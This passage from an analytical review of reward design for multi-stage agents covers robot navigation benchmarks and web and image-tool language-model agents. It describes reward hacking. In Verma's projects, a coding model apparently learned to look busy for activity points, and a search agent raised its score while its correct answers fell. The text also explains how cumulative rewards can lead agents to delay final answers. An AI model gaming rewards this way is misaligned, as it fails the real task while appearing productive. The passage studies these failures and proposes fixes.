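|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 24% | 10% | 24% |
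| Builds a map of image features | 70% | 45% | 27% | 46% |
| Builds a map of recognised objects | 79% | 51% | 22% | 40% |
| Given a complete map with all goals | 94% | 74% | 48% | 62% |

If the agent with the complete map had a 94 per cent chance of finding each goal, it would find three in a row 83 per cent of the time. It actually succeeded 48 per cent of the time, so something else became harder as the number of goals grew.

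### Why success fell in MultiON

In an additional analysis, Wani and colleagues reported that once the agent with the complete map had found its first goal, it found the second about 80 per cent of the time, and after the second it found the third about as often. Its overall success rate was 48 per cent, so it must have found the first goal in only about 75 per cent of episodes. It was therefore doing worse than the agent trained to find one object even before the first switch.

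Although a stall before the first checkpoint would produce the same pattern, episodes with three goals lasted only 276 steps on average, so at most 11 per cent can have reached the 2,500-step limit. Wani and colleagues conclude that most ended with an incorrect FOUND action.

They then allowed the agent one wrong FOUND, and success on three goals rose from 48 to 66 per cent. With 20 allowed, it rose to 85 per cent. When the program called FOUND automatically near the goal, success was 89 per cent. The agent could therefore reach the objects in most episodes, but it often called FOUND at the wrong moment.

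Another test suggests that this happened because the agent had trouble telling its current goal from the other objects on the map. When the map showed only the current goal instead of all three, success with three goals rose to 81 per cent, close to the 83 per cent expected from the one-goal result, even though the reward was the same.

Agents without a complete map also had to explore and remember. The agent that mapped image features found its second goal 74 per cent of the time if the object had come into view earlier in the episode, and 54 per cent otherwise. For the agent without a map, the figures were 53 and 51 per cent. Most of the 20-point difference probably comes from the map, since any tendency for objects that come into view early to be easier to reach would have helped both agents.

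Training on one object did not prepare the agent to find several. With a complete map, the agent trained on single goals made only 12 per cent progress when given three goals, less than the 33 per cent it would have made by finding just the first object every time. The four-legged robot's single-goal policy worked much better on a sequence of goals, probably because it received the position of its current goal and had no other goals to confuse it with.

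### Rewarding progress towards every remaining goal

If the order of the goals doesn't matter, the designer can avoid a target switch altogether. Gireesh, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Agnostic Multi-Object Navigation*, let a simulated robot find household objects in any order. At each step, it earned:

r = 2 for finding an object + 0.1 · (n/N + total decrease in distance) − 0.01

N is the number of objects still to find, n is the number the robot has just moved closer to, and the decrease in distance is summed over all N objects. Finding an object removes it from the sum, but the reward still depends on the others.

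With three objects, the robot succeeded in 72.3 per cent of episodes. An adapted version of an earlier method, which rewarded only the decrease in distance, succeeded in 61.7 per cent. The methods also differed in other ways, so the extra term n/N may not have caused the improvement.

This term could in principle cause a return-seeking loop, because the robot earns it for approaching objects but doesn't lose it for moving away. For example, the robot could take ten steps towards all the remaining objects, turn round in six steps, walk back and turn round again. The changes in distance cancel, but the robot earns 0.1 on each of the ten approaching steps and loses 0.01 on each of the 32 steps, so it gains 0.68 per round. Gireesh and colleagues do not report such loops. They updated the robot's destination only every 25 steps, which may have made a loop harder to discover.

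In one study, a robot succeeded 70.7 per cent of the time when it had to find two objects, and adding a third did not lower that rate. But the robot had 1,000 steps to find three objects and only 600 to find two. With a limit of 500 steps, success with three objects fell to 63.7 per cent. The effect of adding goals therefore depends partly on the time allowed.

### Success at each stage

*LifelongCrossNav* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a more recent system on a new benchmark of 927 episodes in multi-floor buildings. The agent must find three household objects in order and learns what the next one is only after finding the current one. The system keeps a three-dimensional map throughout the episode. It chooses where to go by fixed priorities and plans routes with a search algorithm, so it has no reward function that could cause a stall.

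It found all three objects in 36.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 16.8 per cent for OneMap, an earlier system with a flat map. These figures cannot be compared with the original MultiON results because the objects, buildings and step limits differ.

Li and colleagues also calculated how often an agent completed each stage once it had reached it. The rates in the table are calculated from their published totals.

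| System | First object | Second object | Third object | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifelongCrossNav | 74.9% | 68.9% | 70.9% | 36.6% |
| Same system, map erased after each object | 74.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% | 36.0% |
| OneMap | 54.6% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 16.8% |

The totals are low mainly because an agent has to succeed three times in a row, rather than because the systems get worse as the sequence goes on. Each system completed the third stage about as often as the second, and OneMap's rate barely changed. The later rates may be slightly inflated, since they include only episodes in which the agent had already found something, and these probably took place in easier buildings.

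The overall success rate also shows little of the benefit of memory. Erasing the map between objects reduced it by only half a percentage point but made the routes less efficient. Li and colleagues score each search by multiplying its success by the ratio of the shortest possible distance to the distance travelled. For the third object, this score was about 37 per cent with the full map and 27 per cent without it. They measured the shortest distance from where the agent stood when it received the new goal, so a poor route to an earlier object did not count against it again.

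In the 288 episodes that required at least one floor change, OneMap found 18.5 per cent of the objects but never all three in one episode, because it cannot plan a route over stairs. It could not have passed the checkpoint, even though its results look like those of an agent that completes the first stage and then stalls.

LifelongCrossNav completed 12.5 per cent of these episodes. Of its failures, 28.2 per cent happened while it was looking for or approaching stairs, mostly because it stopped making progress or ran out of time. Li and colleagues suspect gaps in its perception of stairs and in its map near stair entrances. Across all the multi-object episodes, mistaking something else for the target caused the most failures (39.6 per cent).

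### How to identify a stall

Success rates for each stage can narrow down where an agent fails, but they can't show whether the reward caused the failure. An agent that completes the first stage but not the second may be waiting because that earns more reward. It may also have forgotten where it saw the next object, failed to recognise it, or not explored the right room.

Logging how long the agent spends near each checkpoint without passing it would rule out some of these causes. An agent with poor memory or exploration usually wanders elsewhere. An agent that stays near the checkpoint until time runs out may be stalling, but it may also be failing to recognise the target or to meet a strict condition, such as an exact heading.

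The critic's value estimates on either side of the checkpoint can help separate these cases. If the estimated value of crossing is lower than that of waiting, and the estimates are close to the returns the designer calculates for a skilled robot, the reward is the likely cause. If the estimate is higher beyond the checkpoint than before it, the robot has a reason to cross, and the designer should check its perception, its controls and the condition for passing.

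A very low estimate beyond the checkpoint is harder to interpret. It may be accurate for a robot that is still unskilled in the second stage, even though a skilled one would earn more reward by crossing. It may also be wrong, since a stalled robot collects little data from the second stage.

The designer can check the critic's estimates by starting some episodes just beyond the checkpoint, as Song and colleagues did between the gates, and comparing the returns with those estimates. If the estimates are accurate but low, the comparison with a hand-written controller described earlier can show whether more skill would make crossing the checkpoint worthwhile.

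## Evidence from language-model agents on multi-step tasks

A language model can act as an agent by reading a web page or a tool's output, writing its next action, such as clicking a link, and reading the result. The basic reward is usually sparse, so developers add rewards for subgoals that each mark the end of a stage.

Web tasks have no equivalent of a robot's measured distance to a waypoint, so a checker has to judge whether the agent has reached a subgoal. The checker may be a program with fixed rules or another language model that reads a record of the attempt. The reward typically grows with the number of completed subgoals, so it rises at a checkpoint instead of dropping as the quadrotor's did. This design can still reward the agent repeatedly for the same subgoal, or give it a reason to put off the last step.

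### Subgoal rewards for web tasks

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called MiRA. A larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into a fixed number of subgoals. For example, the four subgoals for finding the total on an invoice are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice and identify the total. Gemini also checks which subgoals the agent has completed in an attempt.

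These checks only give a yes or no, so the program converts them into a progress score between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent completes the first two of three subgoals at steps 2 and 4, and its successful attempt ends at step 9. The score rises evenly to 1/3 at step 2, then to 2/3 at step 4 and 1 at step 9. Even if the agent completes the third subgoal at step 6, the score keeps rising until step 9, so that the last steps, such as checking the result and exiting, also count as progress.

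A network called the potential critic learns to predict this score, P, from the current page and the agent's earlier actions. The reward for each step is:

r = task reward + 0.3 · (P after the step − P before it)

Without discounting, the progress terms add up to at most 0.3 per attempt, compared with a reward of 1 for success. The formula resembles potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor, so it does not strictly guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Wang and colleagues accept this in return for more frequent feedback.

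Completing the subgoals is only a rough guide to success. In a validation test, 79 per cent of the attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded at the task, and only 60 per cent of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal. Unlike a racing drone, which has to pass every gate, a web agent can sometimes reach its goal by another route.

The main test used WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks on shopping, map, forum and software-development sites. The table shows success rates for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. All three reinforcement-learning methods started from the version trained by imitation.

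| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9% |
| DigiRL | 33.3% |
| WebRL | 35.1% |
| MiRA | 43.0% |

Without the potential critic, success levelled off at about 35 per cent, averaged over three runs. The subgoal reward therefore accounts for about eight of the twelve percentage points MiRA gained over imitation.

### Attempts that ended on the first two subgoals

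Before reinforcement learning, the agent often used up its time on the first two subgoals. By the sixth round of training, it moved through the subgoals in sequence. Its early behavior resembles a robot stalling before its second stage. The subgoal reward cannot have caused this, because the agent had so far only imitated demonstrations and had not yet received that reward.

Wang and colleagues attribute failures mainly to the agent's weak planning and self-correction. Their only criticism of the reward is that it is sparse. They also warn that subgoal rewards cannot help an agent that never reaches the first subgoal, either because exploration is too difficult or because the agent misreads the page.

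Another language model sorted the failures. An attempt counted as stuck if it failed while repeating the same action or a short sequence of actions. About 33 per cent of attempts got stuck after training by imitation alone, compared with 25 per cent after WebRL and 21 per cent after MiRA. The agent trained only by imitation repeated itself without any reward for doing so, so these repetitions are not the usual kind of loop, in which an agent repeats actions to collect reward.

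A test without further training also suggests that agents get stuck partly because of poor planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48 per cent of its attempts. When it had a checklist of subgoals and reviewed its progress before acting, it got stuck in 40 per cent, and its success rate rose from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent. The checklist didn't change the reward, so in at least some attempts the model must have got stuck because it lost track of the task.

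After MiRA training, the agent wrongly treated the task as finished in about 31 per cent of attempts. The MultiON agents made a similar mistake by calling FOUND at the wrong moment. Wang and colleagues suggest that training rewards successful endings so strongly that agents try to finish without being sure. The model that judges success also often accepts attempts that reach the right page without checking the details of the answer.

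### Paying for the total or for the gain

Language-model agents can collect repeated rewards just as robots can. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use tools to examine a series of images. In one task, the agent reads text in several images and then identifies the one that contains a certain word. It can see only the current image, so it has to store notes about the earlier ones.

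Each task has a graph of subgoals, including the final answer. A program checks the evidence for each subgoal and counts it only if all its prerequisites are also complete. Let Φ be the share of subgoals completed so far. Leaving aside partial credit for retrieving notes, the two rewards are:

- cumulative reward: r = Φ after the step
- net-progress reward: r = Φ after the step − Φ before it

With the net-progress reward, each error also costs as much as one average subgoal.

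The cumulative reward is a level reward, so it counts a completed subgoal again at every later step. In a 20-step task with five equally weighted subgoals, a subgoal completed at step 4 and kept until the end adds 0.2 at each of 17 steps, or 3.4 in total. Under the net-progress reward, the same subgoal adds 0.2 in total because it is counted only once.

Chen and colleagues prove three properties of the net-progress reward in their proposition on shaping:

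- The progress score reaches 1 only if every subgoal is complete, including the answer.
- Losing a subgoal and completing it again earns no net progress, while any errors along the way still cost something.
- Partial credit for retrieving notes cannot raise the progress score of an unfinished attempt to that of a finished one.

A reward that depends only on the progress score before and after a step adds up to zero around every loop only if it is the difference between the values of a single function at those two scores. Ng, Harada and Russell's result on potential-based reward shaping has the same form when there is no discounting.

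Chen and colleagues compare two agents to show how the cumulative reward can favor one that never answers. In a 20-step version of their example with five subgoals, one agent completes the first four immediately and never answers. It earns 0.8 per step, or 16 in total. The other makes steady progress and answers at step 20, for a total of 10.5. The net-progress reward gives them 0.8 and 1, so the agent that finishes scores higher.

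The fast agent gains by withholding its answer only if a correct answer ends the attempt. In that case, answering at step 2 earns 1.8, while waiting until step 20 earns 16.2. If the attempt continues after a correct answer, answering at step 2 earns 0.8 + 19 = 19.8. The cumulative reward can therefore make an agent delay its final success, like the robot that waited just short of B. It does not cause a stall at the earlier subgoals, because completing each one raises the reward on every later step.

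### The measured effect

Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each reward, using the same starting point, training budget and update rule. The table shows how often each trained model completed every subgoal, including the answer.

| Reward | 500 test episodes | 200 new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| No progress reward | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Net progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |

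The net-progress reward beat the cumulative one by 3.2 points on the larger test, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 to 5.6. This interval accounts for chance differences between test episodes but not between training runs. The cumulative reward did slightly worse than having no progress reward, but the gap was only six episodes out of 500.

The result supports rewarding net progress, but it does not show that agents delayed their answers. The update rule weights each action only by its immediate reward, so the agent does not directly learn to maximise the totals in the example. A simpler explanation is that training on the cumulative reward can reinforce useless actions. Once one of five subgoals is complete, every further action that preserves it receives a reward of at least 0.2, even if the action achieves nothing else.

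The whole method had a larger effect on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model completed 60.0 per cent of 200 tasks after training with the method, compared with 48.5 per cent after standard training with a reward for the final answer. When Chen and colleagues kept their update rule and changed only the reward, the rate rose from 53.5 to 60.0 per cent.

### Collecting points without finishing

Verma (2026) warns in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that an agent completing a web form may keep filling fields and never submit the form if each filled field earns points on its own.

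Suppose that filling a field earns 0.1, submitting earns 1 and ends the attempt, and the agent has 30 steps. Filling four fields and submitting earns 1.4, while filling fields for all 30 steps earns 3. Repeatedly filling fields would then be a return-seeking loop. The agent could earn more by submitting on the last step, but it would have to learn when to do so. Verma offers the web example as practical advice and does not support it with success rates from a web agent.

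The book reports measurements from two related projects. In one, a model with 14 billion parameters tried to fix bugs in software repositories. It earned points for passing tests and for signs of activity, such as running commands and changing code. After 146 training steps, only about 5 per cent of its attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the extra points taught the model to look busy.

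The figures show that the model failed to learn the task, but they are weak evidence that it was collecting points instead. Its average reward fell slightly, from about 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146, but would have risen if the model had been getting better at earning points. Verma lists other causes, including the rarity of successful attempts, the model's limited ability and a training set of only about 280 tasks.

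The second project gives clearer evidence that an agent can earn points at the expense of its goal. A search agent earned points for correct answers and for using text it had found, and lost points for unnecessary searches and badly formed commands. Between training steps 500 and 1,000, its training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Because the points were for features of the search and the answer, the case does not show an agent stopping before a later stage.

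### Paying for steps only if the task succeeds

Verma's remedy is to make the step rewards conditional on the final goal:

r = goal reward + gate · step rewards

For the web form, the gate is 1 if the agent submits the form successfully and 0 otherwise. Filling fields for 30 steps without submitting now earns nothing, while filling four fields and submitting still earns 1.4. But the agent can still increase its reward by filling fields repeatedly before it submits. If it does this for 29 steps and then submits successfully, it earns 3.9. To prevent this, the program must also reward each field only once, or reward only net progress.

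For the search agent, Verma used a gate that opens gradually as the answer improves. With F for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1, the gate is:

F / (1 + e^(−F))

The gate's value is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from earning points in ways that reduced correct answers, and that a version without it did worse. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Two evaluations of the best version gave average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma has not resolved the difference. Verma also estimates that it takes about 16 training runs per method to establish a five-point difference between two methods, and acknowledges that most of the book's own two-point gains were based on too few runs.

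Early in training, a strict gate can leave the agent with only a sparse reward, because it receives no step rewards if no attempt succeeds. Verma therefore recommends starting with a softer gate and switching to a strict one once the agent sometimes succeeds. Penalties for unsafe or repeated actions should always apply. Rewards for progress should require a check of the page itself, for example that a field contains the correct value, because a click alone doesn't show that the agent made progress.

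MiRA and ViStep-RL do not need a strict gate against repetition, because they pay only for net progress.
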